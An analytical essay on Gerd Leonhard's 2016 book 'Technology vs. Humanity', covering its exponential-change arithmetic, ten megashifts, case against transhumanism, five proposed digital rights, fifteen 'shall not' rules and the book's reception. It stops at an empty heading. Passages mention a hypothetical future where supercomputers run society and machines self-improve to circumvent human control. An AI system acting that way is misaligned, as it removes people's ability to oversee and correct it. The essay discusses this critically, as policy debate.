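# Gerd Leonhard's "Technology vs. Humanity" (2016): its arguments, its reception and its forecasts ten years on

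## The author, the book and its claim about accelerating change

*Technology vs. Humanity: The Coming Clash Between Man and Machine* (2016) is a short book by Gerd Leonhard, a German futurist who studies trends and advises companies and governments on their possible consequences. Leonhard argues that digital and biological technologies are advancing faster than people can adapt to them, and that societies should decide soon how far to let them into human life.

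Leonhard came to the subject through music. He was born in Bonn in 1961, studied theology there, moved to the United States and earned a diploma in jazz performance at Berklee College of Music in 1987, according to Berklee's 2001 profile *Alumni Pioneers Advancing In Cyberspace*. He worked as a guitarist, started an internet company called Online Music Library in 1997, and then started LicenseMusic.com, which licensed recordings to film-makers and advertisers. In 2005 he and David Kusek, a music-software entrepreneur, published *The Future of Music*. He now lives in Zurich, runs a firm called The Futures Agency and speaks for a living. He has had more than 2,000 speaking engagements in over 60 countries since 2004, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*.

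Fast Future Publishing, based in Kent, England, published the 172-page *Technology vs. Humanity* in 2016. In the prologue, Leonhard describes the book as "a spirited manifesto rather than a guidebook". He wants a debate about what role technology should play, a question he thinks experts have neglected in favour of what is possible. In *Explore the key messages in Gerd Leonhard's book 'Technology vs Humanity'*, a summary he updated in February 2017, he says he meant the book's title, which sounds like a forecast of war, as a provocation. He calls himself a hopeful optimist, 90% positive and 10% worried, and he worries that the 10% could grow as fast as everything else.

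The book has twelve chapters. The first three describe the forces driving change and consist of a prologue, a chapter on what machines can and cannot imitate in people, and one on "megashifts", Leonhard's word for ten broad technological trends he expects will together transform society. Chapters four to seven cover consequences, including automation, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), dependence on devices, and the glut of data and media he calls digital obesity. Leonhard then weighs caution against boldness, asks what happiness is, argues for a digital ethics, imagines the year 2030 and closes with a call for decisions. Throughout the later chapters, he returns to the human qualities he calls "androrithms" and the rules he proposes to protect them.

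### Exponential, combinatorial, recursive

Leonhard writes that three words stood out as he worked on the book. One is *exponentially*, which describes a quantity that multiplies by the same factor in every period. He bases his account on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He concedes that physics may stop chips from shrinking much further, but argues that technology in general follows the same pattern. His most striking example is the price of reading a human genome, which he puts at around $10 million in 2008 and about $800 in 2016. He adds that people expect change to come in equal steps, so they notice little during the early stages of repeated doubling.

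Change is *combinatorial* when several technologies join and strengthen one another. Leonhard says machine intelligence, the Internet of Things and gene editing have begun to do this. In the genome example, cheap sequencing would yield the data, remote computers would store the genomes of perhaps two billion people, and artificial intelligence (AI) would do much of the analysis. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 could then turn a finding into a treatment. Leonhard expects the biggest shifts to come from combinations like this one, though he offers no way of measuring them. He also overlooks that such a process can go no faster than its slowest step, and clinical trials do not double in speed every two years.

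Change is *recursive* when a technology helps to improve itself. If AI systems can build better AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, which could lead to what writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. Leonhard cites the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence, meaning AI that out-thinks people in almost every regard, and asks what would stop engineers who had built a machine with an IQ of 500 from building one with an IQ of 50,000. In 2016 he thought this "not yet on the immediate horizon". His case does not depend on it, since surveillance, lost privacy and data theft were already serious enough problems. In slides for a Helsinki talk, Leonhard (2019) kept "exponential" and "combinatorial" but replaced "recursive" with "convergent".

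Leonhard moves from claiming exponential growth to claiming recursive growth when he writes that the time needed for each exponential step is "declining in many fields". The second claim is much stronger, because recursive growth can shorten the doubling time itself, making growth faster than exponential. It would need evidence of its own, which he does not supply.

From this he draws his headline claim, that the 20 years after 2016 will bring humanity more change than the 300 years before. He does not say how he measures change. If he means the level of a technology that doubles steadily, the claim is almost trivial. Each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined, so the claim would hold at any point on the curve if the doubling time were under 20 years. If he means how people live, chip speed is poor evidence, especially since he insists that humans stay "linear" while technology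 does not. Leonhard calls the claim an understatement because change is exponential and combinatorial. He also argues that the steam engine and the printing press stayed outside the body, whereas implants, brain-computer interfaces and genome editing would go inside it, and he writes that the 300 years may then grow to 3,000. This second argument concerns the kind of change and does not depend on doubling times.

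### The world at "four"

Leonhard argues that the early doublings in exponential change, such as from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.04 to 0.08, pass unnoticed. He believes most fields had reached about four by 2016, so the next step would take them to eight, whereas linear growth would take them to five. He calls this the pivot point and also "the inflection point of an exponential curve".

In his online summary, Leonhard counts six steps from 4 to 128 and arrives at a roughly 30-fold change in about ten years. The sequence 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 contains six numbers but only five doublings, which make a factor of 32, so the 30-fold figure is about right but the count of steps is wrong. The ten-year figure is less reliable, because Leonhard has technological power doubling every 12 to 24 months, depending on the field, and five doublings would therefore take anywhere from 5 to 10 years. Over a full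 decade, the slower rate gives a factor of 32 and the faster one a factor of 1,024, a range too wide to be of much use to a planner.

Leonhard takes one of the examples in his prologue from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google engineer, who expects a single computer to match one human brain by 2025 and all human brains together by 2050.

| Example in the prologue | Change | Period | Implied doubling or halving time |
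|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human genome | $10 million to $800, a factor of 12,500 | 2008 to 2016 | about 7 months |
| Range of electric cars | 50 to 300 miles, a factor of 6 | seven years | about 32 months |
| Power of one computer (Kurzweil's forecast) | one brain to all brains, a factor of about 8 billion | 2025 to 2050 | about 9 months |

Two prices eight years apart cannot show that the price fell steadily, and the rise in car range fits a straight line of about 36 miles a year as well as it fits a doubling. Even taken at face value, the figures give rates that differ by a factor of more than four, so it is hard to see how "most fields" could all be at four at the same time.

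Jack Swearengen (2017), in the book reviews of *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, recommended the book but raised a more basic objection, that exponential curves have no inflection point. He guessed that Leonhard had in mind the "hockey stick" graph of global temperature, a long flat line that turns sharply upward. He asked whether energy use, food production and transport were really rising exponentially, and whether the word was only a metaphor. Because so much depends on it, he wished Leonhard had been more rigorous.

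Swearengen is right. At an inflection point, a curve switches from bending one way to bending the other. Exponential growth has the form y = A × 2^(t/T), where A is the starting level, t is time and T is the doubling time. Its slope always increases, so the curve bends upward throughout and has no inflection point. The level doubles in every period T, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 4 to 8. The number four depends on the choice of unit. In units 400 times as large, the same technology stands at 0.01, and in units a quarter of the size it stands at 16. Someone writing in 1986 could have chosen a unit that put 1986 at four.

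An S-shaped curve does have an inflection point. The standard one, the logistic curve, rises almost exponentially at first, reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, and then flattens out. New products often spread this way because a market has only so many buyers. RethinkX's *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots* gives the example of cars replacing horses in New York, where Fifth Avenue went from one car in 1900 to one horse in 1913. But reading Leonhard's inflection point as one on an S-curve would weaken his argument. Growth on an S-curve is fastest at the inflection point and slows from there, so a world that had reached that point in 2016 would have had less acceleration to fear. The early part of an S-curve also looks so much like an exponential that growth figures alone may not distinguish the two until growth starts to slow.

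Leonhard's "four" can be read more charitably, because steady growth can carry a quantity across a threshold set by something other than the curve. When the price of a genome dropped from $10 million to $5 million, few hospitals had any reason to care. The drop from $1,600 to $800 was also a halving, but it brought the test within the budgets of far more hospitals. Leonhard seems to have something similar in mind, because he describes a lower threshold, beneath which people can hardly tell that anything is happening, and an upper one, past which the doublings would "overwhelm our understanding". Four lies between them, where people can notice the change and still have time to act. This is a reasonable claim about a window for political decisions, but it needs a separate argument for each field, since there is no reason to expect genome prices, car batteries and privacy to reach their thresholds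 in the same year.

Leonhard borrows a phrase from Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, in which a character explains that he went bankrupt "gradually, then suddenly", and thinks it describes exponential change perfectly. The threshold reading fits the phrase too, because debts can grow at a steady pace for years before the creditors stop waiting and the borrower goes bankrupt.

### The ten megashifts

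*The Megashifts*, the opening of the third chapter, lists the changes Leonhard calls megashifts: digitization, mobilization, screenification, disintermediation, transformation, intelligization, automation, virtualization, anticipation and robotization. He defines a megashift as a huge evolutionary step for society that seems gradual at first and then has a very sudden impact. Older innovations mostly arrived one after another, but he argues that many of the megashifts began together and are now sweeping through society at the same time. In the full chapter, which also appeared in Portuguese as *As megamudanças*, he finds something to welcome and something to fear in nearly all of them.

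Digitization turns goods and services into data. Customers pay less and have more choice, while workers may face fewer jobs and lower wages. An Uber ride, for example, is cheap for the passenger, but Leonhard doubts that drivers can make a living from it in the long run. Virtualization replaces a physical thing with a version on remote computers. A customer with a 3D printer could download the design of a phone case and print it at home, without shipping. The savings can be large, but there are fewer physical points of control, and security becomes harder.

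Mobilization moves computing from the desk to the hand and wrist, and later perhaps into the brain. Leonhard's examples include Scanadu, a home device that measures vital signs and sends them away for instant analysis. It is meant to provide diagnosis at a fraction of the usual cost, but people whose devices are always on become easy to track, predict and manipulate. Screenification moves print, and eventually eyesight itself, onto displays. A surgeon wearing a headset could see a patient's data during an operation. Leonhard fears that people who wear headsets all day will no longer know what is real and won't want to take them off.

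Disintermediation cuts out the middleman. An author who publishes directly through Amazon keeps up to 70% of the revenue from an e-book, compared with 10% from a traditional publisher. But the platform may become a new middleman. Leonhard thinks Uber did this to the taxi trade, and he wants companies that disrupt a market to build a working replacement for it. Transformation, the vaguest entry, covers what organisations have to do in response, as when a carmaker becomes a provider of mobility. The benefit is survival, and Leonhard says little about the downside, except that the process takes foresight, courage and patient investors.

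Intelligization makes objects and software able to learn. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program that taught itself to play Atari video games, and then AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Such programs start from basic learning rules, data and a great deal of computing power, and they can find strategies that people might never have discovered. Leonhard considers this both an advance and a main reason humanity faces such a deep challenge. Anticipation means acting on a prediction before anyone asks. For example, a digital assistant detects that a flight is late and notifies the people at the next meeting, or police software combines crime statistics, phone locations and social media, and an officer visits someone who has done nothing yet. Leonhard fears that anticipation will lead people to let software think for them, lose track of who made a decision, be unable to check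 the machine's reasoning, and hand over more and more tasks.

Automation replaces people with machines, which greatly increases efficiency and, Leonhard expects, will cause widespread unemployment. He leaves the subject to his fourth chapter, but his online summary gives a good example. By his figure, the average airline pilot spends less than three minutes of a flight actually flying, and so may be unable to take over in an emergency that leaves 45 seconds to decide. Robotization gives all the other trends a physical form. Better batteries, materials and image recognition should make robots cheap and useful. He gives a general warning about them, that technology could become the purpose of life when it ought to be a tool.

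### Music as a test case

Leonhard has worked in the music trade, and his fullest example comes from it. He writes that a CD with 12 songs used to cost about €20 in Europe, while €8 a month now buys access to 16 million songs on Spotify. The price per song has fallen enormously, but listeners don't necessarily spend less. A year of Spotify at that price costs €96, nearly as much as five CDs, so a subscriber who used to buy fewer than five a year now spends more.

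Several megashifts combine in music. Once a song is a file, nobody has to ship a disc, a phone can play it anywhere, and a musician can reach listeners without a label's distribution network. Kusek and Leonhard anticipated the broad change in *The Future of Music* (2005). They wrote that access to music would replace ownership, and that the industry would collect $6 billion a year if half the world's active internet users paid $2 a month. They also wrote that record labels in their familiar form might not survive such a shift. In the 2016 book, Leonhard drops this caution and calls it a certainty that the big labels will cease to exist, because distributing music is no longer profitable.

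Music changed format as Leonhard described. In 2014 recorded music earned $14 billion worldwide, with CDs as the main source of income, and Spotify had 15 million subscribers, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. Ten years later the industry earned $29.6 billion, 69% of it from streaming, and Spotify had 263 million subscribers. For 2025, IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts streaming at 69.6% of revenue, or more than $22 billion. Leonhard's "margin-destroying Digital Darwinism" explains the collapse of the CD but not the later doubling of income, which probably owes a good deal to regular payments from people who had bought few records or none. Spotify's subscribers doubled about every 29 months, while the industry's revenue took most of the decade to double once.

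Automation has since reached the music business. Software could learn to make songs only because songs had already been turned into data. TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026) reported that the streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, 44% of its new music, although they drew only 1–2% of streams.

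### Does the list explain anything?

That order of events is the closest the chapter comes to an explanation. Leonhard remarks that one can digitize everything, make it intelligent, and then automate and virtualize it. Read this way, the ten megashifts are hardly ten separate forces. The chapter lists books under digitization and again, as Kindle files, under virtualization. *The Megashifts Reshaping Our World*, Leonhard's Global Sustain article on the same theme, calls screenification "very much related" to the two entries before it. Anticipation is one use of intelligization, robots are by his own account the sum of everything else, and transformation is a reaction to the rest. Perhaps four steps remain: things become data, the data goes everywhere, machines learn from it, and machines act on it. The disappearance of middlemen is an effect of these steps on a market.

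The items on the list have also varied. Leonhard (2015), in *Gerd Leonhard's Megashifts*, listed ten, with decentralisation in place of the book's transformation. A year later, MediaBUZZ's *What does it mean to be human in a digitally transformed world* reported seven. Leonhard's summary of February 2017 has thirteen. It omits transformation, and its additions include datafication (recording things that used to pass between people unrecorded) and augmentation (using devices to extend human abilities). Leonhard, in *Megashifts*, a column for the electronics distributor Avnet Silica, also includes both, and suggests that "rehumanization" might be the most important megashift of all. Adding a cause to a theory should change what one expects to happen, but these additions do not.

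His rule that everything that can be digitized will be has a related weakness. Unless someone defines "can" in advance, a defender can dismiss any exception by saying that it could not be digitized after all. Leonhard gives a sequence, from music through banking to food and energy, but does not explain the order. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) had already grouped similar changes into six "megatrends", and neither scheme gives readers a basis for choosing between six categories and ten. Both classify change, and a manager could use Leonhard's list to identify which of these pressures affect a particular business.

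## The warning that people could be reduced to machines, and the rules proposed against it

Leonhard's argument for worrying about these trends has five steps, spread over several chapters. First, technology has no ethics. Second, markets reward companies for replacing human qualities with software. Third, people hand over skills and decisions to the software because it is convenient. Fourth, the tools become ends in themselves. Fifth, people adapt to their machines or merge with them, and become less human.

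### From convenience to dependence

"Technology is neither good nor bad; it simply is," Leonhard writes in *Technology vs. Humanity*, but he does not excuse its makers. He compares those who disclaim responsibility for what their products make possible to the American gun lobby, with its slogan that people kill people and guns don't, and dismisses this defence as too easy. If a tool has no ethics, somebody else has to supply them, and he complains that the people who build and sell technology leave its harms for others to deal with.

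Leonhard does not expect markets to protect human qualities. The book's prologue, which appears with an interview in AESC's *How can executives and researchers ensure that they’re using social media effectively*, describes replacing these qualities with technology as "simply too much of a business opportunity to question". His example is the market for longer life, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis puts at $3.5 trillion. Nobody has a comparable incentive to look after compassion. Talking to Simpleweb, Leonhard asked how anyone could make money from compassion, empathy or companionship, and said that societies must protect them like nature reserves.

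Meanwhile, customers cooperate by using Google Maps to find their way, TripAdvisor to choose restaurants and Gmail to draft their replies. Leonhard calls these services "external brains" and thinks they are moving from knowing their users to representing them, and then to being them. In *Are you ready to abdicate your humanity* (2016), he summarized the sequence as automation, abdication and, potentially, abasement.

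Leonhard's examples involve different losses. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map loses little as long as the phone works, but a pilot who rarely flies by hand may have to take over in an emergency that the autopilot cannot handle. Leonhard recognizes some of this, since he would let software plan a route but not decide whom a company hires or fires. He asks where to draw the line but does not answer. A workable rule would be for people to keep a skill if they must step in when the machine fails, and to keep making a decision if it affects someone else who may demand reasons. Even that rule would not cover everything he wants to keep. He expects translation software to become 99% perfect but still wants schools to teach languages, because he values talking to someone without a device in between.

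Leonhard's formula is "Technology is not what we seek, but how we seek". He means that technology should be a means rather than an end, and he thinks social networks have reversed the two. Facebook started as a way to find friends and became a data-mining and advertising business. LinkedIn helped people make business contacts, but Leonhard complains that it now reserves its most useful features for people who pay. In an August 2016 interview with Steven Umbrello, *Interview with Gerd Leonhard and his New Book TECHNOLOGY vs. HUMANITY*, he added that Facebook had distorted the words "friendship" and "like", and that Tinder had turned old courtship rites into swipes.

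Leonhard's argument uses the word "purpose" in two senses. A tool can become its user's purpose, as when someone checks a phone for the sake of checking it. A tool can also serve the purposes of the company that owns it at the user's expense, even if what users want stays the same. The LinkedIn example shows only the second. Rules on data and competition might address the LinkedIn problem, but they would do little for someone who cannot put the phone down. Leonhard does not separate the two senses, perhaps because compulsive use often makes the company's business profitable.

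The last step in Leonhard's argument is putting machines inside the body. In early 2017, he expected brain-computer interfaces or implants to connect people directly to the internet within five to eight years. He asks who would turn down such powers, and warns that once they became normal, people might be unable to function without them. This is the best-supported part of his argument because it doesn't depend on a theory of human nature. If enough colleagues have the implant, someone who refuses it could lose their job.

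### Magic, manic, toxic

Leonhard's sixth chapter describes the same path as a change in how technology feels to people. A new device seems like magic, then people use it manically, and then it becomes toxic to something they care about. He fears that exponential technologies may go through all three stages in "a very short timeframe". The post *From Magic to Manic to Toxic* (2021) reprints this passage and compares technology to a drug that is tolerable or even good in reasonable doses but ruinous in large ones.

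His main example is digital obesity, which Leonhard (2019), in *New Podcast! Chapter 7*, defines as accumulating so much data, media and connectedness that they are certain to harm health, well-being and happiness. *Digital Obesity or Analogue Anorexia* (2016), an adapted extract from the book, cites half a billion tweets a day and 400 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. He describes an outward abundance alongside an inner scarcity, in which people lose track of what matters. Boris Hajoš, reviewing *Technology vs. Humanity* in the Croatian journal *Suvremene teme*, notes that Leonhard thinks digital obesity could be harder to control than overeating because digital food is cheap and available everywhere, and has no visible side effects to warn people off.

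The definition of digital obesity counts an intake as excessive only when harm is certain, so it cannot help anyone discover how much is harmful. Nor is there a common unit, like body weight, for comparing an hour of notifications with an hour spent on a difficult essay. Leonhard partly concedes this when he says that what people consume matters as well as how much, and contrasts junk data with intellectually challenging content. That sounds more like malnutrition than obesity, though his remedy, a balanced digital diet with time offline, would suit either.

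Leonhard does not think technology is mostly harmful, and he calls its mixed promise "HellVen", a blend of hell and heaven. In the heaven, which resembles *Star Trek*, nobody has to work for a living and technology has solved most problems. In the hell, supercomputers or their owners run society and keep unaugmented people as pets or slaves. Leonhard says he does not consider the dystopia likely. He also uses HellVen for a single future that is good for some people and bad for others, as when automation pleases a large company and ruins its employees. The second use is more helpful because one can check who gains and who loses.

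In the prologue that AESC reprinted, Leonhard estimates that 90% of technology's possibilities could turn out well and 10% may already be troublesome. He would like the split to be 98/2 and fears that the bad share could grow to 50% or more. Elsewhere he uses the same figures to describe his own mood, and in the Umbrello interview the 10% is a rate of public discomfort, so the figures can hardly be treated as measurements.

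Leonhard fears that the 10% will grow as fast as everything else, but if benefits and harms double together, the split stays at 90/10. The harmful share rises only if harms grow faster. If harms doubled every year and benefits every two years, for example, the two would be equal after a little over six years, but Leonhard gives no reason to expect such a difference. He could fairly answer that the absolute amount of harm matters too, since a society that can cope with ten large frauds a year may not cope with ten thousand, even if benefits grow as well.

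### What machines can do and what they can be

Leonhard contrasts algorithms with "androrithms", a word he coined for the human qualities that matter most to people. In *What are androrithms*, Leonhard (2016) includes empathy, compassion, creativity and storytelling, along with mystery, serendipity, mistakes and secrets, which he expects to become relics soon. He also uses the acronym CORE, for creativity, originality, reciprocity and empathy, on the book's website, *Technology vs. Humanity*.

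To show the difference, Leonhard says that a supercomputer can win at chess or Go but cannot talk to a two-year-old. He says that someone who meets him in a hallway gets a basic understanding of him in an average of 1.4 seconds. A computer given seven years of his browsing and social-network history, which he estimates at 200 million data points, still does not understand his values and feelings.

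These claims are about what machines could do in 2016, and they might not hold for better machines. Leonhard's more basic claim is that machines are "duplicators and simulators". He allows that they may one day read, analyse and possibly understand human values and beliefs, but says they will never exist in the world as people do. He calls this kind of existence *Dasein*, a German word that literally means "being there". The philosopher Martin Heidegger used it for human existence, the life of someone who finds himself in a world he did not choose, cares how things go for him and knows he will die. On this view, a machine could say all the right things to a grieving widow without being compassionate, because nothing is at stake for it.

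No improvement in AI performance could refute the claim that machines lack Dasein, so the claim does not show what machines will be able to do. Leonhard overreaches when he writes that machine intelligence will lack emotional intelligence for the foreseeable future *because* machines are not beings. Tests can show whether software can recognise that a customer is upset and choose a soothing reply. The lack of Dasein also does not protect anyone's job, because an employer who wants calm customers may be satisfied with simulated empathy.

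The distinction is more useful for explaining what people might lose. Leonhard worries that software will end up "cheating the world" by promising things it cannot deliver. He also worries that people will come to treat it as nearly human, especially once they can talk to it as they do to friends. If he is right about Dasein, the danger grows as the simulation improves, because fewer people will notice that the care is missing.

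He also writes that giving machines the ability to "be" might qualify as a crime against humanity. This is hard to reconcile with his certainty that they will never have that ability, because there is no need to ban something impossible. He may mean that even the attempt is wrong, or he may be less certain than he sounds.

### Happiness and the case against merging

Leonhard judges technology by whether it makes people happy, and he distinguishes two kinds of happiness. In an extract from the ninth chapter, *Happiness in the digital age* (2020), he describes hedonic happiness as a passing high that easily becomes a habit, and says that people often call Facebook a "pleasure trap". The other kind, eudaimonia, the Greek word for flourishing, is a deeper contentment. He thinks technology is good at supplying pleasure but not eudaimonia.

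For support, he cites the psychologist Martin Seligman, who lists pleasure, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishments as the conditions in which people seem happiest. According to Hajoš, Leonhard holds that technology can help with pleasure and accomplishment but not with relationships or meaning. Seligman's list does not quite support the contrast between pleasure and happiness, because it counts pleasure as part of happiness. The claim about relationships is also doubtful, since video calls can help a grandmother stay close to a grandchild on another continent. Leonhard can still reasonably say that a company that earns money from attention has more reason to offer quick pleasures than lasting ones.

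This view of happiness leads him to reject transhumanism, which he calls one of the most troubling developments he has seen in 15 years as a futurist. He writes that it is "frankly a rather delusional idea" to seek happiness by transcending humanity through technology. His chief opponent is Kurzweil, whom he also names as a great influence. Kurzweil told an audience in 2015 that people would expand the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and become "more godlike". Leonhard agrees that computers will soon have the capacity of a brain, though they lacked it in 2016. But he thinks that giving up humanness for unlimited non-biological intelligence would be a downgrade.

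One of Leonhard's arguments for this is that transhumanists tend to see a person as a giant machine and then propose to improve the machine, leaving out whatever does not fit that picture. Another comes from the philosopher Jesse Bailey, whom he quotes at length. Bailey follows Heidegger in holding that people live authentically only by facing their own death, so a technology that hides death also hides the need to live that way. This counts against promises of immortality but not against longer lives, since someone who lived to 300 would still be mortal. The appeal to Dasein, Heidegger's term for the human way of existing, has a similar gap. Even if no machine can have it, a woman with a chip in her brain was still born and will still die, and Leonhard does not show at what point she would stop existing as a human being does.

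His slogan is "embrace technology but don't become it". In practice, he supports editing human genes if it could defeat cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease, but opposes using the same technique to program babies or create human-machine hybrids. This is close to the familiar distinction between treatment and enhancement. Editing an embryo to remove an inherited disease is a hard case for both, because it treats an illness and designs a baby at once, and the slogan does not settle whether parents may do it.

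### The middle course and the five rights

In the eighth chapter, Leonhard sets out his general approach to such choices. Precaution means examining a technology's possible consequences before going ahead. The opposing "proactionary principle", which the transhumanist philosopher Max More introduced and the sociologist Steve Fuller developed, favours pressing ahead and correcting mistakes later. In *New Podcast* (2019), a page of extracts from the chapter, Leonhard rejects both extremes. He warns that too much precaution could paralyse research or drive it underground, and perhaps lose a cure for cancer. Too much proaction could lead to an arms race in AI weapons that kill without human supervision, or to lasting damage to the atmosphere from rogue weather experiments.

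Leonhard argues that pressing ahead was fine during technology's early doublings but may not be now that it has reached "four". That number is arbitrary, but his examples suggest a better test: whether a mistake can be undone. Precaution makes more sense for an altered gene, which nobody can recall once several generations have inherited it, than for a bad app, which a company can withdraw within a day.

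For daily life, Leonhard proposes five rights, which he sets out in *Five new human rights for the Digital Age*:

- **To remain natural.** People must be able to work, shop and use public services without technology on or inside their bodies. Leonhard fears a "wired or fired" world in which employers demand headsets and later implants.
- **To be inefficient**, where that "defines our basic humanness". Remote diagnosis may be cheaper than a doctor, but nobody should penalise patients who prefer the doctor or refuse to store their health data online.
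- **To disconnect.** Employees and insured drivers must be able to switch off connection and tracking.
- **To be anonymous**, as long as this harms nobody. He makes an exception for banking, and wants protected spaces for political opinions, personal pictures and medical advice.
- **To employ people instead of machines.** Companies that do so should not suffer for it. Governments could give them tax credits, or tax companies that replace large numbers of staff, and spend the money on retraining.

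Most of these rules protect people who refuse a technology and leave everyone else free to use it, which makes them easier to defend than a ban. But they cost money. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $20,000. A tax credit would have to cover the $40,000 difference to make the employer indifferent. If the machine's cost halves every two years, as Leonhard's account of technology would suggest, it falls to $5,000 after four years and the credit has to rise to $55,000, nearly the whole wage. An automation tax avoids that expense by making the machine more expensive to use, but competitors in countries without the tax can still automate at the lower cost.

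### The fifteen "shall nots" and the council

The tenth chapter adds fifteen prohibitions. Leonhard admits that some may prove oversimplified, impractical or utopian, and offers them only to start a discussion. Leonhard, in *The 15 “We shall not” statements from my latest book*, gives the full list, and four of its entries concern human control of AI and other machines:

- Number 2 forbids allowing technologies such as AI, the Internet of Things and robotics to govern or "essentially" direct humans.
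- Number 5 reads: "We shall not empower machines to empower themselves, and thereby circumvent human control."
- Number 8 forbids letting bots, platforms or other intelligent technologies take over essential democratic functions that humans should carry out themselves.
- Number 13 forbids requiring robots to make moral decisions, or equipping them to challenge human decisions.

Rule 5 bears directly on recursive change, but it can be read in two ways, and a regulator would have to know which was meant. It may prohibit all self-improving AI, on the assumption that self-improvement always escapes control, or it may prohibit only self-improving AI that does escape control. The second reading would allow a laboratory to let AI build better AI under supervision.

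The other eleven fall into four groups.

| Aim | What Leonhard would rule out | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people human | Planning for people to become technology; altering human nature by manufacturing new creatures; adding powers that erase the line between man and machine; demanding that people be "exponential" | 1, 3, 4, 14 |
| Protect trust and privacy | Replacing trust with tracking; total surveillance in the name of total security | 6, 7 |
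| Protect culture and chance | Replacing real-life culture with simulations; reducing human flaws to suit machines; using prediction to abolish mistakes and mystery | 9, 10, 11 |
| Limit commercial pressure | Building technology with the primary goal of addiction; mistaking a clean algorithm for human reality, or giving technology undue power because it pays | 12, 15 |

Several of these rules depend on motive, which makes them easy to evade. Few companies have addiction as their *primary* goal. They want it because it brings revenue, so number 12 as written would apply to almost none of them. A rule against particular features, such as endless feeds, would be less ambitious but easier to enforce. Number 4 also goes further than the right to remain natural, because it stops people who want augmentation from having it rather than only letting people refuse it.

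Leonhard wants a Global Digital Ethics Council to settle such matters. In *New podcast*, a page of extracts from the tenth chapter, he says the council would define the ground rules and most basic values of a fully digitized society. It would work from a secular ethics, an idea he takes from the Dalai Lama, and produce "a compass, not a map" that would allow innovation while still protecting what is human. Hajoš adds in a review that the council would limit and monitor the reach of technology, and asks who would set it up.

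A committee of respected people could write a statement of values in a year, but policing laboratories takes inspectors, penalties and governments willing to accept both. In January 2019 Leonhard (2019) proposed starting with national councils, then adding one for the European Union and finally a global one. That order is more practical, but it postpones the global council, which his argument needs most. He worries about rogue states and about a laboratory in a secretive country that learns to program superhumans, and a national council elsewhere could not stop either.

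### Whether the argument is consistent

Leonhard writes in his prologue that pretty much everything that can be digitized probably will be, and in the same sentence that there are things people should not attempt to digitize. The warning would be pointless if the prediction held whatever people did. The best way to reconcile them is to read the prediction as a description of what markets do when left alone, and the warning as a call for rules to change that. This reading fits what he says elsewhere, that markets will not regulate themselves and that people create the future by their decisions. It does not fit his slogan that everything that can be digitized "will be", which drops both the "pretty much" and the "probably". Companies with trillions of dollars at stake have every reason to oppose such rules, and he says little about how to overcome their opposition.

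Leonhard's call to protect human qualities also conflicts, less obviously, with his advice to businesses. He tells them that whatever cannot be automated will become extremely valuable, and that customers buy relationships rather than technology. If so, companies should be competing to supply empathy, and it would not need protection. Perhaps he means that human attention will command a high price only after automation has made it scarce. By then fewer people may know how to give it, and only the rich may be able to afford it.

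The hardest case is the rule against machines that make moral decisions or challenge human ones. In the Umbrello interview, Leonhard says that machines should not have ethics even if that were possible. Yet he also wants people to design technology that knows, respects and protects human differences, and he asks his readers to imagine a self-driving car that does not know when it may kill an animal on the road. A car needs some instruction for that situation. Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish a machine that applies a rule people have written from one that forms its own moral judgements. A car that brakes for a dog because its designers decided it should is applying a rule.

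Number 13's ban on machines that challenge human decisions is harder to justify. Read literally, it would forbid engineers to build hospital software that warns a doctor about a lethal dose, or a car that refuses its driver's order to accelerate into a crowd. Leonhard is presumably thinking of machines that overrule people and cannot be stopped. A narrower rule would let machines warn or refuse as long as humans could switch them off. The literal rule also conflicts with his other aims. A machine that never questions an order would obey its owner even when the owner is an employer telling it to track staff after hours, and Leonhard's own picture of hell includes a society run by the owners of the machines.

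## How reviewers and readers judged the book

Most of the people who reviewed *Technology vs. Humanity* worked in or near the technology business. Their reviews appeared on the websites of a privacy association, a magazine about connected devices and a law firm, and on a futurist's blog. Small academic journals in the United States, Croatia and Turkey also covered the book. Searches that named the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, and searches in German and Italian, found no review in a major newspaper, although other papers may have reviewed it.

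In *O meu novo livro "Tecnologia vs Humanidade" já está disponível para pré-leitura*, the Portuguese version of his announcement, Leonhard (2016) quoted advance praise from five people but no newspaper. The internet critic Andrew Keen called the book "a brave manifesto for a more human world". Keen, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and the novelist David Brin all endorsed the book, and all three are on the list of influences that accompanies Leonhard's interview with Umbrello, so they were praising a book that drew on their own work.

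### Praise from the trade press

Courtney Gabrielson (2016) wrote "I loved this book" in *Book review*, for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Gabrielson compared reading it to drinking from a firehose and filled the margins with questions and replies. Gabrielson noted that the book is written mainly in rhetorical questions, and that Leonhard cares more that readers ask them than how they answer. An editor's note under the review announced Leonhard as a keynote speaker at the association's data protection congress in Brussels that November. Gabrielson may well have been sincere, but the association had an interest in making its speaker look good.

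Bob Emmerson, a freelance telecoms writer, was sceptical at first. He wrote in *IoT Now* that gurus' predictions tend to be pretentious and often turn out wrong, but that he lost his doubts within minutes. He called the book "brilliant" and described its theme in the publisher's promotional words because he could not improve on them. His one reservation was about the Global Digital Ethics Council. He thought the need for it was overwhelming but could not see who would set it up, since Silicon Valley would be "eating their own lunch" and the United Nations had an "abysmal" record.

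Eric Sinrod, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris, found the five proposed rights thought-provoking. He doubted that businesses would accept them voluntarily, because competition and cost savings would drive their decisions, and thought the rights had a chance only with government support. Leonhard would probably agree. The online magazine Morning Future illustrated the need for ethics with a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medicine. Engineers could program the robot to use force once the likely harm passed a set level, but people would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

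None of these writers tested Leonhard's figures or his account of exponential change. They treated the book as the start of a conversation, as he had asked.

### Two cheers from a transhumanist

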